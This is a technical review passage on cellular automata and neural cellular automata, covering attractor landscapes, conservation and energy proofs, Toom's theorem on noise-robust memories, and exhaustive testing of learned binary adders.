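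The method is also hard to apply to two-dimensional rules. For Life, even with blocks of two by two cells, we have to check all 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, configurations of a six-by-six square. For a learned circuit with eight bits per cell, like the checkerboard rule of Miotti and colleagues, the same square has about 5 × 10⁸⁶ configurations. A standard NCA has continuous values and random updates, so we can't list its possible blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld name probabilistic automata and differential equations as a greater challenge for future work.

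### Mapping the states of a whole NCA

For an NCA, researchers can instead treat the state of the whole grid as a single point and follow how it moves. Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* for an NCA that grows a gecko. The gecko starts green and changes colour when it receives an external signal. The grid has 60×60 cells with 17 channels each, so its state at any step is a list of 61,200 numbers.

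The researchers wanted to find the rule's attractors, which are configurations, or cycles of configurations, that many others lead to. Stovold had claimed in 2023 that the signal switches the gecko back and forth between the same two attractors. But each signal might instead have moved it to a new state that only looked green or blue.

They ran the NCA for 20,000 steps, with a signal every 150 steps, and trained an autoencoder on the recorded states. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each state to two numbers, which can serve as coordinates on a map, so successive states form a path.

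Stovold and colleagues made such maps for four stages of training. After 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, the path led from the seed to a green gecko and then to a blue one, where it ended. After 4,000 and 10,000 epochs, it formed a loop between green and blue. The training loss also changed abruptly around 4,000 epochs, apparently because the rule had learned to turn the gecko green again.

A flat map can show a loop that doesn't exist in the original high-dimensional data, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. The researchers therefore used persistent homology to look for loops in the original data.

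This method draws a ball around every data point and slowly enlarges all the balls. If the points lie on a ring, the balls eventually join into a closed band around a hole, and only much later do they fill it. A hole that lasts over a wide range of sizes indicates a real loop, while noise tends to produce holes that close almost immediately. The data from 1,000 and 2,000 epochs had no large loop, but the data from 4,000 and 10,000 epochs had exactly one, which supports the claim that the gecko returns to the same green state.

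The test would still show a single loop if each turn of the staircase rose by much less than the distance between neighbouring data points. Twenty thousand steps include about 133 signals, so any drift must have been slow, but even a slow drift could matter over millions of steps.

The maps also don't show exactly what happens when the gecko seems to be at rest. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund et al. (2026) point out that earlier work assumed a correctly working NCA settles to a fixed point and treated oscillation as a failure. They argue that the type of attractor matters for predicting stability and long-term behaviour.

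### Damage that changed the gecko's colour

Stovold and colleagues then damaged the gecko at step 600, while it was blue, by setting the pixels in the middle to zero. It recovered as a green gecko and stayed green for the rest of the run.

Persistent homology found one loop, as it had before the damage. A path that leaves a ring and rejoins it somewhere else doesn't add a lasting hole, so the method can't show where the path rejoins. A recovery test based on the number of loops would have passed this run, even though the gecko had returned to the wrong attractor.

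To find out why, the researchers chose points on a two-dimensional map, reconstructed a full grid state from each, ran the NCA for a few steps and drew an arrow from each point to the resulting state's position on the map. Arrows from the upper part of the map led to the green gecko, and those from the lower part led to the blue one. The damage had pushed the state into the upper part.

These arrows suggest which kinds of damage would change the colour, but they are less certain than the observed run. Two coordinates can't determine 61,200 numbers, so each arrow starts from one reconstruction out of many possible grids. Two kinds of damage that land at the same place on the map could have different effects.

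The timing of signals also mattered. When the researchers kept sending a signal every 150 steps after the damage, the next one arrived before the gecko had fully recovered. The state then spiralled between the two attractors, and persistent homology found several loops.

Guichard and Nichele used a similar map to follow the hidden channels of their digit classifiers. A student given the teacher's hidden values started where the teacher's path ended, then moved to a different end point. They take this as a sign that the student did more than read off the teacher's answer, although the map follows only one digit.

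### From single cells back to the whole

The map is much less clear when each point represents a single cell instead of the whole grid. Stovold and colleagues reduced a million states of living cells from the gecko to two dimensions and got many tangled clumps. Each clump seems to be a state a cell can settle into, depending on its neighbours. The researchers think the whole-grid map is simpler because training compares the whole picture with the target and doesn't constrain individual cells in the same way.

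They then tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers also use to study language models. It represents each input with a large number of features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable property. This autoencoder had 1,088 features for the 17 channels of a cell. About 90% of the features were never used, and five to eight features were enough to reconstruct any one cell almost perfectly.

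The researchers averaged the features over all living cells at each step and plotted the averages. The loop between green and blue reappeared, although the autoencoder had received only single cells. They consider this non-trivial. But every cell's state includes its colour, so an average of the original 17 channels might also separate the green geckos from the blue ones. Comparing the two plots would show how much the sparse features add.

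The method failed on two other NCAs. For a 12-channel NCA that produces a woven texture, the autoencoder used exactly 12 features, which were essentially the channels themselves. For the 24-channel Haeckel model, it found only two features, both related to colour. Stovold and colleagues suggest that the texture model has no channels to spare, while the Haeckel model uses its spare channels to store colour redundantly. This is still a guess, since there is only one example of each kind.

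Persistent homology gave a result for the texture only after the researchers changed how they sampled it. The method is too slow for millions of points, so they used samples of about 1,000. A sample of 0.136% of the cell states from the whole grid showed no clear structure. Sampling 12.5% of the states from a 20×20 window revealed two loops and an enclosed hollow, which suggests the surface of a doughnut. This worked because the texture repeats, so a small window contains much the same patterns as the whole grid.

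Whole-grid maps have a similar problem when a grid contains several independent objects, because the number of combined states multiplies even if each one behaves exactly as before. Stovold and colleagues found that their methods began to work less well with several geckos on one grid.

### Which starting configurations each model covers

Only an exact coarse-graining holds for every starting row, because we check its condition on every possible set of three blocks. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (Jain and Nichele, 2025) instead uses how often each block occurs in observed runs, so its results leave out blocks that never occur in those runs.

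A particle model depends partly on observation. The velocities and collisions follow from the rule table, so they hold wherever the same particles occur. The frequencies were measured on rows of 149 cells, with each starting cell set by a coin toss, so a forecast for longer rows or a different share of 1s needs new measurements. An unusual starting row may also contain a domain that nobody has catalogued, like the long-lived pattern that made the forecast for Density 4 inaccurate.

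The gecko map is based entirely on observation. It covers the states the NCA passed through after growing from its seed, with signals at roughly the same place each time and damage to the middle of the body. If someone damages the tail instead, they can use the arrows to guess which colour will return, but they need a new run to find out.

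## Proving global properties from the local rule

For some rules, a finite check of the rule table proves a property of every run on every grid. Each proof relies on a particular feature of the rule. For example, the rule may conserve a quantity, or its cells may influence one another equally in both directions.

### Conserved quantities

Under Rule 184, the traffic model, a car moves right if the next cell is empty. Let J(a, b) = a(1 − b), which is 1 if a cell with state a holds a car and the cell to its right, with state b, is empty. Otherwise it is 0. A cell with state c and neighbours l and r then has the next state

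c + J(l, c) − J(c, r)

The second term represents a car arriving from the left, and the third represents a car leaving to the right. The formula matches all eight entries of the rule table. For example, 110 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and 100 gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

To count the cars after one step, we add up this formula over the whole ring. Each J appears once as an arrival and once as a departure, so the J terms cancel. A ring of 149 cells with 60 cars will therefore always have 60 cars, and the same argument works for a ring of any size. This means Rule 184 can't perform density classification, which would require turning those 60 cars into a row of 0s.

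Boccara and Fukś, in *Number-conserving cellular automaton rules*, give a test that doesn't require finding J first. For a rule f that reads three cells, the total is conserved on every ring exactly when every neighbourhood x, y, z satisfies

f(x, y, z) = x + f(0, y, z) − f(0, x, y) + f(0, 0, y) − f(0, 0, x)

If this condition holds, we can add it up around the ring. Every term on the right except x cancels with a term from the next cell, which leaves the old total. To show the condition is also necessary, we place x, y and z on an otherwise empty ring and set the total after one step equal to x + y + z. We then do the same with 0, y and z, where the total must be y + z. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the condition.

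Two quicker checks can rule out many candidates. The rule must map a neighbourhood whose cells all have the same state to that state, and half the entries of a two-state table must be 1. Life has 140 live entries out of 512, so it fails the second check. The rule that takes the majority of three adjacent cells passes both, but it erases an isolated 1 and fails the full test for the neighbourhood 100, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

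Boccara and Fukś also show that checking rings of 2n − 1 cells is enough for a rule that reads n cells. For a two-state rule with n = 3, that means running one step on each of the 32 possible rings of five cells. *Universality and Decidability of Number-Conserving Cellular Automata* extends the test to two and more dimensions, and *Number-conserving cellular automata with a von Neumann neighborhood of range one* (2017) gives a version for cells that read only themselves and their nearest neighbours.

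Conservation is rare among arbitrary rules. Only 144 of the 7.6 trillion three-state rules that read three cells have it.

### Energy functions

Another kind of proof uses an energy function, a number that can only fall as the rule runs. In five-cell voting, for example, each cell takes the more common state among itself and its four nearest neighbours. This rule is symmetric, meaning that if cell A's update counts B's state, B's update also counts A's.

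Maldonado, Montealegre and colleagues (2023), in *Local Certification of Majority Dynamics*, give a short proof that all such runs end in a fixed point or a two-step cycle. Let E(t) be the number of disagreements between each cell at step t + 1 and the five cells whose votes it counted at step t. The proof compares E(t) with E(t − 1):

- E(t − 1) compares the cells at step t with their voters at step t − 1. Because voting is symmetric, we get the same number by comparing the cells at step t − 1 with their voters at step t.
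- At step t + 1, each cell has the state that won the vote at step t, so it disagrees with at most two of its five voters.
- If the cell had the other state at step t − 1, it disagreed with at least three of those same voters.
- E therefore falls by at least 1 for every cell whose states at steps t − 1 and t + 1 differ.

E can't fall below zero, so eventually every cell has the same state as it had two steps earlier. E starts at no more than two disagreements per cell, so a grid of N cells settles within 2N steps. A ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, but every run on it settles within 200 steps. A checkerboard is one such two-step cycle, because each cell's four neighbours outvote it and it flips at every step.

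The same argument works for many other rules. According to *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017), Goles and Olivos proved the general result, and Poljak and Sura found it independently. Suppose cell u becomes 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs, Σᵥ aᵤᵥxᵥ, exceeds a threshold θᵤ, and otherwise becomes 0. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, as long as aᵤᵥ = aᵥᵤ. The energy is

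E(t) = −Σᵤᵥ aᵤᵥ xᵤ(t + 1) xᵥ(t) + Σᵤ θᵤ [xᵤ(t + 1) + xᵤ(t)]

and symmetry gives

E(t) − E(t − 1) = −Σᵤ [xᵤ(t + 1) − xᵤ(t − 1)] · [Σᵥ aᵤᵥxᵥ(t) − θᵤ]

If a cell is 1 at step t + 1 but was 0 at step t − 1, both brackets are positive. If it went from 1 to 0, the first bracket is negative and the second is negative or zero. On a finite grid, we can raise the thresholds very slightly to exclude zero without changing the rule. Every cell that differs between the two steps therefore lowers E. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) extends the result to cells that have one threshold for switching on and another for switching off.

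The guarantee depends on the order of updates. If cells with symmetric weights update one at a time and give no weight to their own state, the run ends in a fixed point, as *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* explains. If they update in blocks, one block after another, cycle lengths can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of cells, as in the majority networks cited in *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015).

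The total energy may be infinite on an infinite grid, so the argument needs to be adapted. *Cold Dynamics in Cellular Automata* (2022) proves that, under majority rules with a symmetric neighbourhood that includes the cell itself, each cell changes only a limited number of times when viewed at every second step. Such rules therefore can't have gliders that travel forever.

The proof doesn't determine which fixed point or cycle a run will reach. Maldonado and colleagues note that predicting majority voting is P-complete on some networks, even planar ones in which every cell has an odd number of neighbours. But a claimed result can be checked locally. Someone who has run the rule gives each cell a short list of the times at which its state changes, treating even and odd steps separately. Each cell uses these lists to reconstruct its own history and its neighbours' histories, then checks that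 they obey the rule. If every check passes, the claimed configuration is correct. On an ordinary grid, the size of each list in bits is proportional to the logarithm of the number of cells.

A standard NCA doesn't have symmetric weights. In its horizontal Sobel filter, a cell's right neighbour has a weight of +2 and its left neighbour −2, so the weights between two horizontally adjacent cells have opposite signs.

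### Symmetries that a rule cannot break

On a grid with joined edges, some configurations, such as stripes, look the same after we shift every cell by a certain distance. Banda, Caughman and Lehman (2026) prove in *Shift-Symmetric Configurations in d-Dimensional Cellular Automata* that a deterministic rule cannot destroy such a symmetry if all cells update together and read neighbours at the same relative positions.

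If a shift leaves a configuration unchanged, it also leaves the next configuration unchanged. To prove this, let s be the configuration, τ the shift and Φ one step of the whole grid. Every cell follows the same rule, so shifting before or after the step gives the same result, Φ(τs) = τΦ(s). If τs = s, then τΦ(s) = Φ(τs) = Φ(s).

No such rule can elect a leader from a start that is symmetric under a shift, meaning it can't reach a configuration in which exactly one cell has a special state. The shift would move that cell, so the configuration would not be symmetric. This holds for any number of states and steps. A uniform grid is symmetric under every shift, so it stays uniform, which is why the coloured-grid circuit of Miotti and colleagues needed a border.

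Cells that share a local rule can still break a configuration's symmetry if they read different relative positions. Banda and colleagues give an example with four cells on a ring, numbered 0 to 3. Every cell copies itself except cell 2, which copies cell 1. The configuration 0101 is unchanged by a shift of two cells, but it becomes 0111, which is not.

Random starts are rarely symmetric, but the starts people choose, such as an empty grid, often are. On a six-by-six grid with two states, 801,064 of the 2³⁶ configurations are symmetric, about one in 86,000.

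The result also applies to convolutional layers with joined edges, and so to NCAs that update all cells together. Banda and colleagues explain that growing NCAs avoid the limit by starting from a single seed cell and updating cells at random. Random updates can break the symmetry in a particular run, but all shifted versions of an outcome remain equally likely. If the starting grid were uniform, a lizard would be equally likely to appear centred on any cell. Rounding errors can also break a symmetry, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

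The researchers checked the mathematical content of their numbered results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the English one. One of the researchers therefore compared the English and formal versions of each theorem, lemma, proposition and corollary by hand. During this audit, a separate check found that a sentence about tasks that require breaking a symmetry had no formal version. The researchers reworded the sentence, then formalised and audited it.

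### Two voting rules under noise

The energy proof assumes that every cell always follows the rule. Suppose instead that at each step, each cell has a small probability p of becoming 0 regardless of the rule. If the grid starts with every cell at 1 and most cells are still 1 much later, the grid can store one bit despite the noise.

Under five-cell majority voting, a two-by-two island of 0s on a grid of 1s stays forever. The five votes for each island cell include three 0s, its own and those of two other island cells, so it stays 0. The votes for each cell outside include at most one 0, so it stays 1. Noise keeps adding more 0s until they take over the grid.

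Toom's rule is also a majority vote, but each cell counts only itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. It is named after Andrei Toom, although Vasilyev, Petrovskaya and Pyatetski-Shapiro had already simulated it in 1969. The rule erases every finite island of 0s, which we can prove by enclosing the island in a triangle.

Let x increase to the east and y to the north, and suppose every 0 lies in the triangle defined by x ≥ a, y ≥ b and x + y ≤ c. A cell to the west of the triangle stays at 1 because it and its northern neighbour are both 1. A cell to the south stays at 1 because it and its eastern neighbour are both 1. A cell on the sloping side, where x + y = c, becomes 1 because its northern and eastern neighbours both lie outside the triangle. The sloping side therefore moves inwards at every step, while the other two sides stay in place. An island of 0s that fits in a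 ten-by-ten square disappears within 19 steps.

Toom's rule lacks the symmetry that guarantees a two-step cycle under five-cell voting, because a cell's update depends on its northern neighbour but that neighbour's update doesn't depend on the cell. Runs of Toom's rule can therefore have longer cycles. On a 64-by-64 grid with joined edges, a single diagonal band of 0s moves by one diagonal at each step and returns to its starting position after 64 steps. The band wraps around the grid, so it doesn't count as a finite island.

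### Toom's theorem

A rule is an eroder if it removes every finite island of wrong cells in finite time. A two-state rule is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Majority-vote rules are monotone, but Life isn't, because a fourth live neighbour can kill a cell. We can check whether a rule with a 512-entry table is monotone by comparing the 2,304 pairs of neighbourhoods that differ in a single cell.

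Toom's 1980 theorem covers every monotone rule that doesn't always return the same state. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli state it in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) for noise that turns cells to 0 on an infinite grid. If the rule erodes islands of 0s, the long-run share of 1s approaches 100% as the noise rate p approaches zero. Otherwise, any amount of this noise eventually removes all the 1s.

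For monotone rules, we can find out whether a rule is an eroder without running it:

- List the smallest sets of neighbours that force the output to be 1 when they are all 1.
- Draw the convex hull of each set, which is the shape a rubber band would make around its cells.
- The rule is an eroder exactly when no point belongs to all the hulls.

For Toom's rule, the sets are the three pairs of voters. Their hulls are the sides of a triangle, and no point lies on all three. For five-cell voting, the sets are all groups of three voters, and every hull contains the central cell. When rules needn't be monotone, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a rule is an eroder, even in one dimension.

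The hard part of the theorem is showing that eroders also withstand continuing noise. Toom's proof traces a wrong cell back through time to the errors that caused it. These causes form a connected structure called a Toom contour. A larger contour requires more errors, so its probability falls exponentially with its size. The number of possible contours grows exponentially with size, but if p is small enough, the probabilities fall faster. As p approaches zero, so does the total probability of all contours, and with it the probability that the cell is wrong.

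This argument gives very cautious limits. For Toom's rule, Swart and colleagues first proved that the memory survives if p is below 3⁻²¹, or about one in ten billion. They raised this bound to one in 12,000 in a companion paper, but simulations suggest the true limit is about 5.3%. Simulations also suggest that five-cell voting keeps its memory if the noise produces 0s and 1s equally often, but proving this is a long-standing open problem.

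The theorem doesn't cover the random mask of a standard NCA. Swart and colleagues cite arguments by Lawrence Gray that letting cells randomly keep their old state can make some eroders unstable and some non-eroders stable. They also conjecture that choosing with equal probability among Toom's rule and its three rotated versions destroys the memory, although each version is an eroder. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) describes stability for such random rules as much less completely understood.

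### Which majority votes keep a memory

Toom's rule was long the only well-studied memory of this kind in two dimensions. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, by Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, describes many others. In the paper, each cell's state is 1 or −1, and the grid stores a bit as its more common state. With probability p, a cell takes a random state instead of the one given by the rule. A bias η between −1 and 1 determines how strongly this noise favours one state.

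A rule is a robust memory if the stored bit survives for a time that grows without limit as the grid gets larger, across a range of noise strengths and biases. Biased noise makes this difficult because it helps islands of one state expand at a steady speed. The rule must therefore remove an island in a time proportional to its width.

Pajouheshgar and colleagues studied majority votes among an odd number of cells in a three-by-three block, with all cells updating together. They proved that such a vote is a robust memory if and only if no half-turn about any cell leaves its voting region unchanged. Of the 256 possible regions, 228 meet this condition.

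Rule A counts the northern, eastern, southern, western and north-eastern neighbours, but not the cell itself. Although it differs from five-cell voting in only one vote, it erases a two-by-two island that five-cell voting would preserve. Three of the island's cells flip at the first step and the last one flips at the second.

The researchers' proof tracks straight boundaries between regions of 1s and −1s. A half-turn swaps the two sides of such a boundary, and a majority vote treats both states alike. If the voting region has half-turn symmetry, a boundary that moved east would therefore also have to move west, so it can't move at all, and a large island with gently curving edges never shrinks. If the region lacks this symmetry, some boundaries do move. The researchers enclose the island in two parallelograms whose sides follow these moving boundaries. Monotonicity keeps the island inside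 both parallelograms as they move at different velocities, so the island is gone once they no longer overlap.

The hull test gives a shorter proof. Suppose the hulls of all majorities share a point. Any line through that point that misses every other voter must have equally many voters on each side, because otherwise the larger side would contain a majority whose hull misses the point. Since the number of voters is odd, the point must itself be a voting cell. As the line turns, the two sides stay equal only if each direction from the point has as many voters as the opposite direction. In a three-by-three block, this condition is the same as half-turn symmetry.

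In larger blocks, voters in opposite directions from the center can be at different distances from it. Pajouheshgar and colleagues give a five-by-five example with voters at (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1), (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The region has no half-turn symmetry, but its voters balance in every direction, and the rule never removes a square island more than ten cells wide.

### Learned memory rules

To find memories other than majority votes, the researchers trained 1,000 neural cellular automata from different random seeds. Each network had one visible channel, no hidden channels and 128 units. Training began from 64×64 grids with one main state and large patches of errors. Each network ran for one to eight steps with noise of up to 5%, and the loss measured how far the grid was from its correct state. The researchers then converted each network into a 512-entry rule table.

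Only 37 of the 1,000 tables were robust memories. None of these was a majority vote, and none treated the two states alike. Thirty-one of them were monotone, and the other six were the only tables in the 1,000 that weren't. Most of the tables that failed behaved like votes with half-turn symmetry.

The paper examines three learned rules, B, C and D, more closely. B and C are monotone. In simulations with all cells updating together, B and C kept their memory up to about 32% and 34% noise when the noise favoured neither state. When the noise always produced the same state, their limits were between 5% and 11%. Training used only simultaneous updates, but all 37 memories also survived when cells updated at random times.

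Rule D works only with noise. Without noise, small islands of −1 on a grid of 1s can last forever. Unbiased noise makes them join up until −1 dominates the grid. Moderate noise that favours 1 makes the islands unstable, and the grid can then keep either bit. A test without noise would therefore reject a rule that works in noisy conditions.

Pajouheshgar and colleagues also report that mean-field theory, which treats cells as independent, wrongly predicts disorder for B, C and D at every noise level. For B and C, the mistake seems to be in the calculation rather than the theory. Without noise, the published formula for B predicts that a grid of all 1s will turn into all −1s, although the rule leaves that grid unchanged. With the sign corrected, the formula no longer predicts disorder at every noise level. It predicts that B keeps its memory up to about 57% noise, which is much too high.

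A general argument supports the correction. Under a monotone eroder, a single wrong cell can't make any cell wrong at the next step, because the error would then reproduce itself forever. A cell can become wrong only if its neighbourhood contains at least two wrong cells. Nine cells form 36 pairs, so if cells are independently wrong with a small probability ε, a fraction of at most about 36ε² will be wrong at the next step. Mean-field theory must therefore predict a memory at low noise for any monotone rule that erodes islands of both states. This argument doesn't cover rule D, which isn't monotone. For D, the paper's supplement contradicts the main text by reporting several possible stable averages, including one above 1, which is impossible.

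The researchers also changed random entries in the rule tables. A, B and C failed more than half the time only after about 50 or more of the 512 entries were changed. The researchers counted a changed rule as a memory if it could still shrink islands of both states when there was no noise, so the result doesn't show how much noise the changed rules tolerate.

A single well-chosen change to the rule can do more damage than 50 random ones. For example, if the rule maps a neighbourhood of nine −1s to 1, a grid of all −1s turns into all 1s in one step and the stored bit is lost. If cells update at random times instead, their neighbours can usually correct such errors, and the stored bit survives at low noise.

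The table separates the proofs from the simulations.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Toom's rule keeps its memory under noise that produces only 0s | Proof up to p = 1/12,000; simulations up to about 5.3% |
| Five-cell voting loses its memory under such noise | Proof for any p above zero |
| Five-cell voting keeps its memory under balanced noise | Simulations |
| Rule A keeps its memory when cells update together | Proof for low enough noise |
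| Rule A keeps its memory when cells update at random times | Simulations |
| Rules B and C keep their memory | Simulations |
| Rule D keeps its memory only with noise | Simulations |

A program could apply the hull test to islands of each state under rules B and C. If both rules passed, Toom's theorem would prove that they are robust memories under simultaneous updates.

### Building these features into training

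A designer can guarantee some of these features before training starts. A network will conserve a total if it learns the flow J between neighbouring cells instead of each cell's next state. Whatever flow it learns, the amount leaving one cell arrives in the next. A random mask must then switch off flows rather than cells, because otherwise some of the total could leave one cell without arriving in the other.

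To allow an energy proof, the designer can use threshold units and make each pair of cells give each other the same weight. A learned circuit is monotone if it uses only AND gates, OR gates, and gates that pass an input through or return a constant. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is also monotone.

Monotonicity seems easy to obtain, since 994 of the 1,000 training runs produced monotone rules although nothing in the design required it. Only 31 of those rules were memories. A designer can apply the hull test after training and discard the rules that fail, which takes much less computation than simulating each rule at many noise levels.

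These guarantees also restrict what a rule can do. If a rule conserves the total of a visible channel, it can't grow a large picture from a small seed in that channel. A threshold rule with symmetric weights can't produce a cycle longer than two steps. An eroder can't keep a lizard on an empty background, because the lizard is a finite island and the rule would erase it.

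## Testing every input on a fixed grid

Many learned rules lack the features that those proofs require, so we have to test them. If a task has few enough inputs, we can test every one. In *NCPU*, Iliya Zhechev and Piotr Walas did this for NCAs that add binary numbers, and they also partly worked out how the NCAs add. The adders gave the right sum for almost every pair of numbers, but the answers often disappeared when the adders ran for longer.

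### Adding with discs of cells

Each bit is a disc with a radius of four cells. Every cell in an input disc starts at +1 if the bit is 1 and at −1 if it is 0. The two numbers to be added are on the left of the grid, and the sum should appear in discs on the right. The sign of channel 0's average over an output disc gives the bit, so a few wrong cells don't change the result.

The adders keep the standard 16 channels and random mask, but each cell reads a 7×7 neighbourhood, so information can travel three cells per step. The input bits start in channels 0 and 1, and everything else starts at zero. Channel 0 later holds the sum, while channel 1 is read-only so that the two numbers remain available throughout the run.

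A training run lasts between 64 and 128 steps. At every step, the loss compares the output discs with the correct sum and excludes the rest of the grid.

All ten eight-bit adders learned the task when the two input numbers were in adjacent columns, taking about 5,100 training steps on average. When both numbers were in a single column, none of ten learned it within 20,000 steps.

### The carry wave

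Adding 1 to 127 (01111111 in binary) produces a carry that starts in the lowest position and passes through seven bits. When Zhechev and Walas ran this sum, they saw a front in the hidden channels move up the output column from the lowest bit to the highest.

They then measured when each output bit settled on its correct value. Bits that received no carry took 6 to 9 steps, and bits at the end of an eight-bit carry chain took 33 to 35. On average across three models, each bit in the chain added about 3.5 steps (2.6 and 3.5 for two eight-bit adders, and 4.4 for a four-bit one).

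To find out whether the sums depend on this wave, the researchers set one hidden channel at a time to zero throughout the run. Disabling most channels damaged every kind of addition. But in each model, one channel mattered mainly for carries:

| Model | Disabled channel | Correct sums without a carry | Correct sums with a carry chain of three or more bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight-bit adder | 5 | 90% | 18% |
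| Second eight-bit adder | 11 | 90% | 0% |
| Four-bit adder | 5 | 88% | 0% |

Only ten of the eight-bit test inputs had no carry, so each 90% means nine correct sums out of ten. With so few inputs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A sum has no carry if the two numbers never both have a 1 in the same position. This is true of 3⁸ = 6,561 eight-bit pairs, so a larger test would be easy.

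The ablation is good evidence that the carry travels from bit to bit and depends on a particular channel. We still don't know what most of the other channels do, or what should keep the sum in place after the last carry has arrived.

### Every pair of numbers

Random tests can easily miss errors in binary addition. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) studied an earlier learned cellular automaton that correctly computed more than 99% of random sums, including sums much longer than those in training. It typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 bits. A k-bit carry has probability 2⁻ᵏ in a random binary sum, so a 20-bit carry occurs in about one sum in a million.

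Adding examples with long carries to the training data didn't solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the resulting models usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 different random starts. Of the resulting adders, 94% began to fail on most sums once the carry reached seven to nine digits. The best one handled carries of 112 digits.

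There are only 256 pairs of four-bit numbers and 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers, so Zhechev and Walas tested every pair at step 128. Testing them all covers every possible carry chain at these sizes. Of 13 four-bit adders, 11 were right on all 256 pairs and the other two failed on one pair each. The two eight-bit adders failed on seven and six pairs. When the sum had to be correct at every step from 64 to 128, only three more eight-bit pairs failed.

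A random sample would probably have missed these errors. If an adder fails on seven pairs, a test of 1,000 random pairs has only about a 10% chance of including any of the seven. But testing every pair soon becomes impractical, since there are 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers.

Even for eight bits, one run per pair doesn't cover every possible outcome, because the mask is random. The grid has 80 × 112 = 8,960 cells, so a run of 128 steps involves more than a million random choices, and a pair that gave the right sum once could fail the next time. The tests show that the average error rate is about one in 10,000, but they don't prove that any particular pair always works. Repeating the failed pairs would show whether the numbers or the masks caused the errors.

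### After the trained horizon

Zhechev and Walas ran four of the adders for 1,024 steps. They report that three lost most of their answers by step 256, while the fourth still had half of them at step 1,024. The share of answers still correct at step 256 ranged from 2% to 69%, so "most" may be too strong for one of the three. The researchers conclude that the models compute the sum but "do not hold it as a fixed point".

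No training run went beyond step 128, so the loss never penalised an adder for losing its answer after that. Each run also started from fresh inputs. Zuo and colleagues used fresh starts for their grow models, and most of those models lost their pictures.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of failure overthinking. Their networks apply one block of layers repeatedly to solve mazes and chess puzzles and to compute running sums of bits. One of their remedies, recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at every iteration. Recall was enough to prevent overthinking on small mazes, but the adders have the same feature in channel 1 and still lost their answers.

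For the other remedy, Bansal and colleagues changed the training. They ran the network for a random number of iterations, then trained it to reach the solution from that point in another random number of iterations. This makes it harder for the network to learn behaviour that works only at a particular iteration. On chess puzzles, accuracy held up over many iterations only when they used both remedies.

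*2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes NCAs for Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The puzzle stays available to every cell, and, like the persist models, these NCAs are trained partly on grids from earlier runs. Zhechev and Walas suggest training for stable outputs as a next step.

### Other conditions the tests left out

The adders always started with empty hidden channels. If someone changed the numbers in channel 1 after the first sum appeared, the second addition would begin with values left over from the first. Bansal and colleagues ran a comparable test on their maze networks. After 50 iterations, they replaced a network's internal values with those from a different maze. Networks with recall returned to the solution of the maze they were still receiving as input.

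*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) defines a network as path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any internal starting state. A network can have this property without settling on a fixed point, so we need to test for the two separately.

**Damage.** *NCPU*'s code page lists noise at every step as future work. A test should also continue after the visible answer has recovered. Kvalsund et al. damaged deterministic NCAs that grow a gecko, and the picture always recovered. But in two of the three models, the grid sometimes entered a different cycle of states. In one model, the centre of the new cycle was 0.6 units from the original, compared with 0.0009 after a run that returned to the original cycle.

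The researchers tested each adder with its bits at the positions used in training. They also trained adders on numbers whose maximum length ranged from three to six bits, then tested them on numbers of up to eight bits, placing the extra bits above the others. At least 98% of output bits were correct, but an eight-bit sum has nine output bits, so as few as 82% of whole sums may have been right. Changing the distance between discs would be a different test, and so would enlarging the grid, which Miotti and colleagues did with the checkerboard circuit.

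### Rounding the state at every step

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a 321-parameter rule for a grid whose cells hold whole numbers. After each step, the program rounds every cell to the nearest integer and replaces negative numbers with zero, so an error smaller than one half disappears instead of building up.

To multiply two n-bit numbers, we start with a grid of 2n rows and n columns. The cell in row i and column j holds aᵢbⱼ, the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other, counting from zero. At every step, each value outside the first column moves to the next row and one column closer to the first. In the first column, each pair of units in a cell becomes one unit in the next row, as in ordinary carrying.

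For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, both columns start as 1, 1, 0, 0, with the lowest position first. The first column then changes as follows:

1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1

The last list is 1001 in binary, or 9, and another step changes nothing.

Wei trained the multiplication rule on numbers of two to six bits and tested it on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Every answer was correct, but the tests used only 200 random pairs at each length up to 16 bits and 50 at each longer length, while there are 2⁸¹⁹² possible pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

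We can check this rule much more thoroughly by looking at neighbourhoods instead of pairs. Under the intended rule, cells in the first column never exceed 3 and all other cells hold 0 or 1, so there are fewer than 7,000 possible 3×3 neighbourhoods, including those at the edges, whatever the size of the grid. If the network gives the correct next value for each one, it will follow the intended rule on every grid.

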